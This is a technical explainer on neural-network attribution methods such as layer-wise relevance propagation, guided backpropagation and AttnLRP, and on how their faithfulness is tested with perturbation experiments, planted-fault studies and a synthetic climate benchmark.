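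Dropping negative contributions also causes a problem that doesn't depend on depth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some LRP rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) - ReLU(x2) doesn't depend on x2, because the last two terms always cancel. With x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the basic rule gives x2 a relevance of zero. The α1β0 rule ignores the negative term and divides the output of 2 between x1 and x2 in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives x2 a relevance of about 0.67.

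### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation needs a different analysis because the negative values it discards at a ReLU depend on the relevance itself, so a fixed chain of matrices can't describe it. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a random convolutional network with one hidden layer and enough filters, the method approximately returns the input image, regardless of which class is being explained.

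Suppose a patch of the image has the values (2, 0), and the random filters point equally often in the directions (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1). The ReLU switches off the last two kinds because they give negative sums on this patch. The output weights of the other filters are random, so about half are negative, and guided backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights. Those that remain are split equally between (1, 1) and (1, -1), so on average they add up to a multiple of (1, 0), the direction of the patch. The ordinary gradient also keeps the filters with negative output weights, which cancel the others and leave only noise.

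The argument depends on having many filters relative to the size of a patch, which is why the recovery works so well in convolutional networks, where patches are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters would bring the error below 0.1 for patches of 3×3 pixels in three colours. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives the whole image, and even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

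Training changes the result, because trained filters don't point equally in all directions. Some patches, such as those without edges, activate few filters and drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the maps of trained networks as partial recoveries of the input image. Their argument that the remaining picture doesn't depend on the class is approximate and relies on the similarity between the weights into different neurons of VGG-16's first fully connected layer.

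Their experiments support this approximation. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching between two randomly chosen classes changed the guided maps far less than the plain gradient maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the guided map. When they combined trained convolutional layers with random fully connected ones, the guided map looked much like the one for the fully trained network.

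This is compatible with Yona and Greenfeld's finding that guided maps marked the digits for one network and the added shapes for another. The two networks had learned different tasks, so their convolutional filters could let different parts of the image through. A guided map can therefore contain information about what a network has learned to detect, while giving almost none about why it preferred one class to another.

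### The argument against deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf's proof that deep Taylor decomposition can justify any map depends on how successive expansions interact. The relevance of a neuron with activation a is its slope times a - r, where r is the neuron's value at the root point. To carry relevance down another layer, the method differentiates this expression. If the root point changes with the activation, the derivative also depends on how it changes.

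For instance, let the slope be 2, the activation 3 and the root point 1. The relevance is 2 × (3 - 1) = 4. If the root point stays at 1, the derivative of the relevance is 2, the same as the network's own slope, so a fixed root point leads back to a form of gradient times input. But the theory does not forbid a root point that follows the formula r = 5a - 14, which also equals 1 at this activation. The relevance is still 4, but its derivative is now -8. The layer below would receive relevance of the opposite sign, although nothing in the network has changed.

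LRP software applies the finished rules without choosing root points or computing how they move, so the proof is not evidence that any particular map is wrong. But the non-negative matrices of α1β0 come from one permitted choice of root points, and no one could have predicted from the theory that these matrices would converge.

Sixt and Landgraf also proved that even when the expansion is done layer by layer, the root point must lie in the same linear region as the input. In a three-layer test network, they checked the weaker condition that the gradient is the same at the root point and the input. Under the γ rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of root points met this condition, and 13.85% gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so those root points could not account for that output. The network was small and had random weights, so these percentages may not carry over to trained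 networks. But the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, which would make the condition harder to meet in a larger network.

### Composite rules

The most common practical solution is to use α1β0 only in some layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a composite rule that uses the basic rule in fully connected layers and an αβ rule in convolutional layers. It reports that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended this composite as "best practice" for deep convolutional networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that composites have been empirically more faithful than any single rule.

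In VGG-16, the basic rule keeps the class information through the three fully connected layers, and the maps change when the weights are randomised. This answers the objection that the map ignores the class. But Sixt and colleagues found that convergence starts again as soon as the αβ rule is applied. The upper layers can then determine how much relevance each area of the image receives, but not how it is distributed within the area.

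Suppose two areas of an image each contain two pixels, and the convolutional layers always divide an area's relevance into 0.571 and 0.429. If the left area receives 3 units for "cat" and the right area receives 1, the pixels receive 1.71 and 1.29 on the left, and 0.57 and 0.43 on the right. If the areas receive 1 and 3 units for "dog", these values swap sides. The maps for the two classes differ, but in both, the first pixel in each area receives about a third more relevance than the second. If the last convolutional layer has 8×8 positions, the class can change the map only on an 8×8 grid, as Sixt and Landgraf point out, so fine outlines within a grid cell are not evidence about the class.

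One extension of the composite adds a flat rule in the lowest layers, which divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. This makes the map coarser, so that it doesn't suggest detail that isn't there. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* presents this as a way to choose the map's resolution.

Sixt and colleagues report that the composite fails on ResNet-50. That network has only one fully connected layer, and the averaging layer beneath it sends the same relevance vector to every position of the last convolutional layer. The later convolutional layers have only 7×7 positions, so a few 3×3 filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

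Contrastive LRP is another attempt to make the map depend on the class again. It subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. When the two maps have converged, their difference is tiny, and rescaling makes it visible. The resulting map varies with the class, but it does not recover the information lost during backward propagation.

### Using α1β0 in shallower networks

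Convergence takes several layers, so a shallow network should be less affected. In a passage that Sixt and Landgraf quote, Montavon and colleagues advise using fewer fully connected layers so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept. In the worked example, 30% of the difference between the classes remains after one layer and 9% after two, so the advice makes sense for a network with one or two fully connected layers.

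A stronger version of this reply is that only extremely deep networks are affected. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) evaluates explanations using a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The α1β0 maps matched the objects in the questions well, and the researchers suggested in 2022 that convergence might dominate only in networks with a very high number of layers.

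Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 α1β0 maps. Changing the question made the maps highlight different objects, but mapping a wrong answer to the same question left the map looking the same. This network combines the question with the image features directly above the convolutional layers, so the question can affect which features are active there. The map can therefore mark the right object without containing information about the answer. If someone retrained the last layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would not show the change.

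The small network in the 2020 experiments is even stronger evidence against the reply. It had only six layers, four convolutional and two fully connected, yet the α1β0 rule still reached a median cosine above 0.999999, which means that almost no information about the starting point remained. Shallowness can therefore answer the objection only for networks with fewer than six layers, and one would have to check this for each network.

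### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that these maps are insensitive to later weights, but interpret them as representing the input information that reaches the decision rather than a score for each pixel. In their view, guided backpropagation and α1β0 both combine the weights of active neurons in a way that makes the result resemble the input. They define alignment as the cosine between the map and the input.

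Their first theorem extends the image-recovery result to a wider family of rules, including α1β0. It covers random networks with one hidden layer and many neurons, provided the weights point equally in all directions. The second theorem is meant to extend the argument to deeper networks. If the relevance in a hidden layer resembles that layer's activations, the resulting map is at least as well aligned with the input as one that starts from random relevance. This result requires the neurons' weight vectors to be equal in length and at right angles to one another. In VGG-16, the random weights nearly met these conditions, but the trained weights deviated more, and alignment was weaker.

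The theory correctly predicted a result that the Gaussian proof could not. Random weights drawn evenly from a ring, which favours no direction, gave about the same alignment as Gaussian weights, while weights drawn from a square box, which favours the directions of its corners, gave much weaker alignment. Alignment also rose as Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient rule with one of the modified rules, one layer at a time from the top.

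Their case against the rank-one explanation is less convincing. They set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, which damaged the maps far more than random weights did. They argue that convergence would predict no change, but removing that many weights can produce columns that are all zero or don't overlap, which the theorem excludes. In another test, they started from only the largest or only the smallest active neurons in a layer. From high layers, both gave the same map, which counts against Binder and colleagues' emphasis on large activations. But rank-one convergence also predicts this result for α1β0.

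Under the alignment account, a map that looks sensible for a random network isn't necessarily faulty. The account also helps explain why these maps can do well in tests that delete the highest-ranked pixels, since those pixels feed many active neurons. But the maps are still missing class information, and the account gives no principle for choosing root points.

Zheng and colleagues used guided backpropagation maps as input images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the features supporting its decision changed. When these features stayed similar, the network's original answer was more likely to be correct. This suggests that the maps retain information the network can use, but a partial copy of the original photograph would also retain such information.

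## Perturbation experiments on the marked inputs

A map can depend on the trained weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Deletion tests, also called pixel-flipping, are meant to detect this fault. If the network relied on the inputs that a map ranks highest, removing them in order of rank should lower the output faster than removing inputs at random.

### A deletion test with four inputs

To remove an input, the experimenter overwrites it with a filling value, such as zero, an average or random noise. Suppose a network adds up contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 1 from four inputs, and removing an input takes away its contribution:

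| Inputs removed | Most relevant first | Random order, on average | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average fall from 10 | 6.4 | 5 | 3.6 |

The usual score is the average fall, called the "area over the perturbation curve". The correct ranking scores 6.4 and the random one 5, so the area between their curves, averaged over the steps, is 1.4. Some later studies use the area between the curves for removing the highest-ranked inputs first and removing them last, here 2.8, because a map then has to get both ends of the ranking right.

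The test uses only the order of the scores. In the two-input network from the LRP example, the basic rule gives x1 and x2 scores of 6 and -1, and the α1β0 rule gives them 4 and 1. Both rules rank x1 first, so they get the same test result, even though one scores x2 as lowering the output and the other as raising it. Setting x2 to zero on its own raises the output from 5 to 6, which matches the negative score. But the test removes x1 first, and removing x2 then lowers the output from 1 to 0, which seems to support the positive score.

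### Early results in favour of LRP

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned an earlier pixel-flipping test for black-and-white images into a general procedure for photographs. They divided each photograph into 9×9-pixel squares and filled the 100 highest-ranked squares, about 16% of the image, with random colours. They did this for 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, and repeated it ten times to average out the effect of the random colours.

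LRP had the largest area on all three collections, and the ε rule did slightly better than α2β1. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, came second. Sensitivity maps, which used the gradient's size but not its sign, came last, and on one collection they did worse than a random ranking. LRP's maps also compressed into smaller files. Samek and colleagues counted this in LRP's favour because a good map should mark only what is relevant, but it is weaker evidence because a wrong map can compress just as well.

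These results did much to establish LRP, but the team included several of its inventors and compared it with only two other methods. They left out gradient times input, which is almost the same as the ε rule with their smaller setting of 0.01. The experiment therefore can't show whether LRP's advantage came from its propagation rules or whether multiplying the gradient by the input would have been enough.

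### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because it has lost information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there.

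They also built a data set with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless inputs, so the ranking seemed reasonably good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

### Retraining after removal

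Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). It applies a saliency method to every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and trains a new network from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new network should have little to learn from. They trained five networks for each setting and compared the results with those for a random ranking and an edge detector.

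Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on three collections of photographs, at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. They were also no better than the edge detector. Averaging with SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, produced rankings far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP and warned against extending their results to untested methods.

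They couldn't explain why the two successful variants worked so well, but noticed that these seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a new network can often work out what a scattered missing pixel contained. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this explanation. In its retraining test on CIFAR-10, smoothing one method's maps brought that method's score level with those of two methods that had done slightly better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in this test and in ROAD (remove and debias), a deletion test that doesn't retrain the network. A blurry map can therefore get a better score without being more faithful.

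A more basic problem is that the test measures a new network rather than the one the map explains. For the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, a faithful map would mark the tag, and the test would remove it. A new classifier trained without the tags could learn to recognise horses, so its accuracy might hardly fall and the map would score badly. The new network can also learn from the shape of the erased region, such as a bird-shaped hole left by a method that always marks the bird.

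Hooker and colleagues accept that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But a small fall doesn't show that the map was wrong, because other pixels may have carried the same information. ROAR is better suited to finding which pixels hold information about the label than to checking which ones a particular network used.

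### Filling values and removal orders

The filling value can decide which map scores better. For f = 3a - b with a = 2 and b = 1, the output is 5. If the filling value is zero, removing a lowers the output to -1 and removing b raises it to 6, so a map that ranks a first does better. If the filling values are instead the input averages, say 1.8 for a and 3 for b, removing a lowers the output only to 4.4 and removing b lowers it to 3, so a map that ranks b first does better. Each filling value acts as a baseline, and a map that uses the same baseline has an advantage.

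The order of removal can also change which map scores better. In the four-input example, suppose map A ranks the contributions as 5, 1, 1, 3 and map B ranks them as 3, 5, 1, 1. Removing the top-ranked input leaves an output of 5 for A and 7 for B, so A looks better. Removing the bottom-ranked input instead leaves 7 for A and 9 for B, so B looks better, because removing an unimportant input should change the output little. If a network only adds up contributions and the test removes all of them, the same map always scores better in both orders. But real tests often stop early, and real networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways.

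### Propagation rules for transformers

Most of the recent perturbation scores for LRP come from transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or patches of an image. For each token, an attention layer multiplies a query vector by the key vector of every token it can draw on, and a softmax converts the resulting scores into attention weights. The layer's output for that token is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

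In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and gives all the relevance to the values. If two tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5, and the values receive relevance of 3 and 2. The drawback is that a token receives no relevance for directing attention to another token.

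Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead split each product equally between its two factors. The values then receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the attention weights. To pass relevance from the weights back to the scores, they derive this rule from a Taylor expansion of the softmax:

Rᵢ = zᵢ · (R'ᵢ - sᵢ · Σⱼ R'ⱼ)

Here zᵢ is a token's score, sᵢ is its attention weight and R'ᵢ is the relevance of that weight. The weights in the example come from scores of 1.1 and 0, which the rule gives relevances of about -0.41 and 0. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score would move attention from the value of 8 to the value of 4. But the scores' relevances don't add up to the weights' total of 2.5, and the rule assigns the difference to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that part of a softmax's output doesn't depend on the scores, since it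 produces equal, non-zero weights even when every score is zero.

The result also depends on an arbitrary constant. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances become about -0.79 and 0.38.

Normalisation layers need a rule because they divide a token's activations by a measure of their size. Doubling all the activations barely changes the output, so gradient times input sums to nearly zero and most of the relevance is lost. CP-LRP and AttnLRP treat the divisor as a constant, which lets the relevance pass through unchanged.

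Researchers still disagree about how to propagate relevance through attention. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a method from the same year that, like CP-LRP, holds the attention weights fixed and sends relevance only through the values.

### Perturbation scores for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues, who again included some of LRP's inventors, measured the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. They used ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet photographs, and the language model LLaMa 2-7b on film reviews and on predicting the next word in Wikipedia. Higher scores are better:

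| Method | Photographs | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | -0.01 | -0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, ε rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP had the best score in every column, but on photographs its new attention rules contributed little. Changing CP-LRP's ordinary layers from the ε rule to the γ rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP scored only 0.13 higher. On text, where both methods used the ε rule, AttnLRP's advantage was larger. The researchers acknowledge that such tests can create unnatural inputs and are sensitive to the value used to replace parts of the input.

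Perturbation experiments can also test the relevance of neurons inside a network. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a relevant neuron that also responded to other texts about cold. Switching off this neuron and strongly amplifying one linked to sweets made the model place ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons affect the output, but amplifying the sweets neuron might have had the same effect even if AttnLRP had picked the wrong neuron for "Arctic".

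### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that AttnLRP ignores positional encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position in a transformer. If a token's meaning contributes 3 to an activation and its position contributes 1, their rule divides a relevance of 8 by giving 6 to the meaning and 2 to the position. They report significantly better results than AttnLRP on images and text, and prove that their rules for encodings inside attention layers conserve relevance. However, the last step of their method adds up only the positive scores, so the map no longer has to sum to the output and leaves out evidence against it.

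*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply by defining rules for basic tensor operations, such as additions and matrix products, so that users don't have to write rules for each new architecture. Its program handled 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, but a program can process every operation and still produce an unfaithful map. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that AttnLRP conserves relevance only in transformers where every token can attend to every other. On other designs, AttnLRP may stop at an unsupported layer or lose relevance without warning.

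*RelP* (2025) uses LRP's rules to estimate how replacing an internal component's activation would change the output, and reports that this estimate is more faithful than one based on plain gradients.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) examines models trained on gene activity in single cells. Like the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, it uses a perturbation test to choose the propagation rules, and it chooses them separately for each architecture. For one combined model, the researchers ranked the genes on some cells and masked them in others, which also tests whether the ranking carries over to new data.

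### Independent checks on transformers

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product makes the relevance map depend on the order of multiplication. For example, a network that multiplies inputs of 2, 3 and 4 outputs 24. If it multiplies the first two inputs first, the final multiplication gives 12 units of relevance to the third input and 12 to the product of the first two, so the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

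They confirmed this on small attention networks without a softmax, which classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. Two versions had identical weights and outputs and differed only in the order of multiplication, but their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79. An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects ordinary transformers.

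For a realistic model, they trained BERT on single sentences (SST) and on full film reviews (IMDB). They compared each map with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one token is removed and the rest stay in place:

| Measure | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences: correlation with leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Sentences: most relevant first (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
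| Sentences: least relevant first (higher is better) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Sentences: area between the curves | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Reviews: correlation with leave-one-out | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Reviews: area between the curves | 6.36 | 6.75 | 3.14 |

On sentences, AttnLRP does better when the test removes the most relevant tokens first, and CP-LRP when it removes the least relevant first. On full reviews, CP-LRP has the larger area, whereas AttnLRP had the larger one for LLaMa 2 on the same collection. The two comparisons used different networks, and the name CP-LRP may not always refer to the same procedure. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP's rules only in the attention blocks, not to the activation functions elsewhere.

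You et al. treat leave-one-out as the reference and conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error, mainly in the middle and later layers. But leave-one-out does worst of the three methods on area, with less than half the area of either LRP method on reviews. A likely reason is repetition. If a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", removing either word may change the output little, so both get low scores, even though removing both would change it a lot. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that a map is bad, and it would be premature to prefer CP-LRP on this evidence.

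### Networks that date a temperature map

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied these tests to climate science. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to identify the decade of a global map of annual average temperature. The maps came from 40 runs of one climate model, each covering 1920 to 2080.

They evaluated the explanation methods on five properties and converted each result into a skill score, where 0 matches a random map and 1 is perfect. If a random map gets 0.2 on a test with a maximum of 1, a method that gets 0.6 has a skill of (0.6 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.2) = 0.5. They averaged the scores over 50 maps. For the fully connected network, the results were:

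| Property | What the tests measure | Results for LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether the map stays stable when the input changes slightly | 0.85 to 0.93, like every other method |
| Faithfulness | Whether removing highly ranked places changes the prediction | Basic rule among the best, at up to 0.6; α1β0 at up to 0.42 |
| Complexity | Whether a few places hold most of the relevance | Ahead of gradient methods on one test; all methods near random on the other |
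| Localisation | Whether the highest scores fall in the North Atlantic | Low for all methods; α1β0 highest |
| Randomisation | Whether the map changes with the weights or the chosen decade | α1β0 worst; gradient methods ahead when the weights change |

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the basic rule did well on the faithfulness tests, while plain gradients and their averaged variants did better on the randomisation tests, which change the weights. Part of this difference comes from the tests, since removing part of the input measures attribution, not sensitivity. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that gradient maps are bound to do worse on such a test. Replacing the removed values with zero gives the basic rule a further advantage, because zero is also its baseline.

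The results also depended on the network. On the convolutional network, a composite LRP rule gave the most robust maps, but it was less faithful than other attribution methods and had the lowest localisation score. The α1β0 rule had the best localisation score on one network and the second worst on the other. Localisation may be a poor measure of faithfulness here, because the researchers chose the North Atlantic in advance and suggest they may have picked the wrong area or size.

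The recommendation for the fully connected network is to use the basic rule and add a gradient-based method to see what that rule misses. This is sensible, but averaging the five scores into a single ranking would be a mistake, because a concise or stable map can still be wrong.

### Physical balance in weather fields

In a deletion test on weather data, removing one variable can produce a state the atmosphere could not be in. Away from the equator, large-scale winds are closely tied to differences in pressure. If the experimenter flattens a low-pressure system but leaves the winds circling around it, no pressure difference remains to balance them. Temperature also limits humidity. Air at 25°C near sea level can hold about 20 grams of water vapour per kilogram. If it contains 15 grams and the experimenter replaces its temperature with an average of 15°C, it then contains about 40% more vapour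 than it normally could.

A network trained only on real or simulated weather has not been trained on contradictory weather states, so its forecast may change because of the contradiction. Replacing a patch of a single variable has a similar effect at the patch's edges, where a sudden jump in temperature can look like a weather front.

Average values are not neutral either. Bommer and colleagues expressed temperature as a departure from the average of their training maps, so zero is the 1920–2080 average. In a warming climate, a map of zeros resembles a year near the middle of that period. Setting parts of a 2070s map to zero therefore removes evidence of late warming and adds evidence for an earlier decade. The same change may barely alter a map from the middle of the period, even in places the network relies on.

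Replacing all the variables in a region with those from another date keeps them consistent with each other, but not with the surrounding weather. An experimenter could also make the change in a physical weather model and let the winds and pressure adjust before passing the result to the network. This makes the input more realistic, but the adjustment spreads to other regions, so the experimenter can no longer attribute the change in the forecast to the marked region.

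## Experiments with a known right answer

In a deletion test, experimenters don't know in advance which inputs the network relies on, but they can avoid this problem by building the task themselves. They can plant a fault in the training images and check whether saliency maps mark it, or generate the data from a formula that fixes how much each input contributes.

### Planted backgrounds in a bird and dog classifier

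Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, deliberately introduced a fault into a network that tells birds from dogs by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When the trained network was shown sky and bamboo pictures with no animal in them, it chose the animal that matched the background 97% of the time, which confirms that it had learned to use the backgrounds.

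They compared the maps from 15 methods with two reference maps. Two of the methods were LRP with the ε rule and LRP with a ready-made composite that uses the flat rule in the lowest layer. The first reference map gives all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. Structural similarity (SSIM) to this map was 0.65 for the ε rule, 0.69 for the composite, 0.62 for the plain gradient and 0.69 for gradient times input. Random noise scored almost zero.

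The second reference map multiplies the first by the method's own map of the empty background. Both LRP versions scored 0.85 on it, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. These higher scores are less convincing because the reference partly depends on the output of the method being tested. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the input, scored 0.98 on this reference but only 0.075 on the first.

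The LRP maps therefore marked the planted backgrounds about as well as simpler methods did. Wrong training labels were harder to detect. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image closely resembled the map from a network that had learned the correct label, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method. The maps may nevertheless be accurate. A network that has memorised "bird" for a photograph of a dog may still use the dog's pixels, and a map of where those pixels are doesn't show that the label is wrong.

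They also passed pictures of clothing through a network trained on handwritten digits. With the ε rule, the maps had an SSIM of 0.77 with maps from a network trained on clothing, but a rank correlation of only 0.01. The two maps of a shirt would look much the same to a person, even though their rankings of the pixels by importance were unrelated.

In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. They saw maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, but none from LRP. The median ratings for these three methods were 2, 2 and 3 for the classifier that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier. Most participants noticed that the faulty classifier's maps did not mark what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants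 rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. This check may not be available in tasks where users can't judge the predictions.

### Faults the user does not suspect

The researchers in the background experiment knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether saliency maps help someone who doesn't know what the fault is. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, or name dog breeds, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one class.

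To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class. A network counted as sound only if fewer than 10% switched, for every signal and every class.

They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LRP. The results are still relevant to LRP, because integrated gradients resembles the basic rule in multiplying gradients by the input's distance from a baseline, and guided backpropagation discards negative values much as the α1β0 rule does. For the tag on hand X-rays, the average SSIM values were:

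| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps for the faulty network resembled the mask (top row), but the maps for the sound network resembled it almost as much, even though that network ignored the tag. Relevance on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on it. Removing the tag, as in the horse photographs, is a much better test.

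The bottom row represents a user who has seen only untagged images. A high value means the faulty network's maps look like those of a sound one, as they did with guided backpropagation. The lower values for the other methods help little in practice, because the user has no sound network to compare with, and two separately trained networks may give different maps anyway.

None of the methods reliably revealed that a network depended on the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. A saliency map can mark the background, but it can't show whether the network is using the blur or the objects there.

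Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, some of whom they warned about possible planted signals. Participants who saw no explanation gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group to reject it had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user picks in advance.

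These results are compatible with the discovery of the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map can confirm a visible fault if the user examines an input that contains the signal and explains the class linked to that signal. Both conditions held for the tagged horses. A user who had looked only at untagged horses would probably have found nothing.

There is little evidence from human studies on LRP itself. Both of these papers cite an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), which found that LRP maps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images, which is the closer test of faithfulness.

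### A synthetic climate problem

A planted fault determines where a map should place relevance, but not how much each pixel should get. In *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) built a task that also determines these amounts and their signs.

The inputs imitate monthly maps of sea surface temperature at 458 grid points, expressed as departures from the seasonal average. The output represents the climate of some region. A formula connects them:

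F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

A function of this form is additively separable, meaning each term depends on only one input. Every term is zero when the temperature at its grid point is average. Changing the temperature at point i from its average to its actual value therefore changes F by exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), whatever the other temperatures are. With a baseline of zero, Cᵢ(xᵢ) is the true contribution of that point.

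The right answer is less clear when inputs interact. If the output is x1 × x2, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, setting either input to zero removes the whole output of 6. The equation alone doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between the two inputs.

Each Cᵢ is a line with five bends, one of which is always at zero. The researchers drew the slopes of the six segments at random, with the same spatial correlations as real sea temperatures, so neighbouring points respond alike. The bends make the difference between sensitivity and attribution easy to see. Suppose the slope is 2 between 0 and 1 and -1 above 1. At x = 2, the contribution is 2 - 1 = 1, but the slope is -1, so gradient times input gives -2. Integrated gradients correctly gives 1, because it multiplies the input by the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 0.5.

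The researchers generated a million temperature maps with realistic correlations between grid points. They trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. The network explained just over 99% of the variance in the output, while a linear regression explained 65%.

### How well the LRP rules matched the true contributions

Over the 100,000 test maps, the basic rule had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. Gradient times input and integrated gradients did equally well, as did occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records how much the output changes. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad had average correlations near zero, as expected of methods that measure sensitivity.

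The α1β0 rule did worse than the basic rule. As its formula implies, it gave every grid point the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output, although the true contributions there were negative. Even when Mamalakis and colleagues compared it with the absolute values of the true contributions, the correlation in this example was only about 0.58. The basic rule reached about 0.82 with the signs included.

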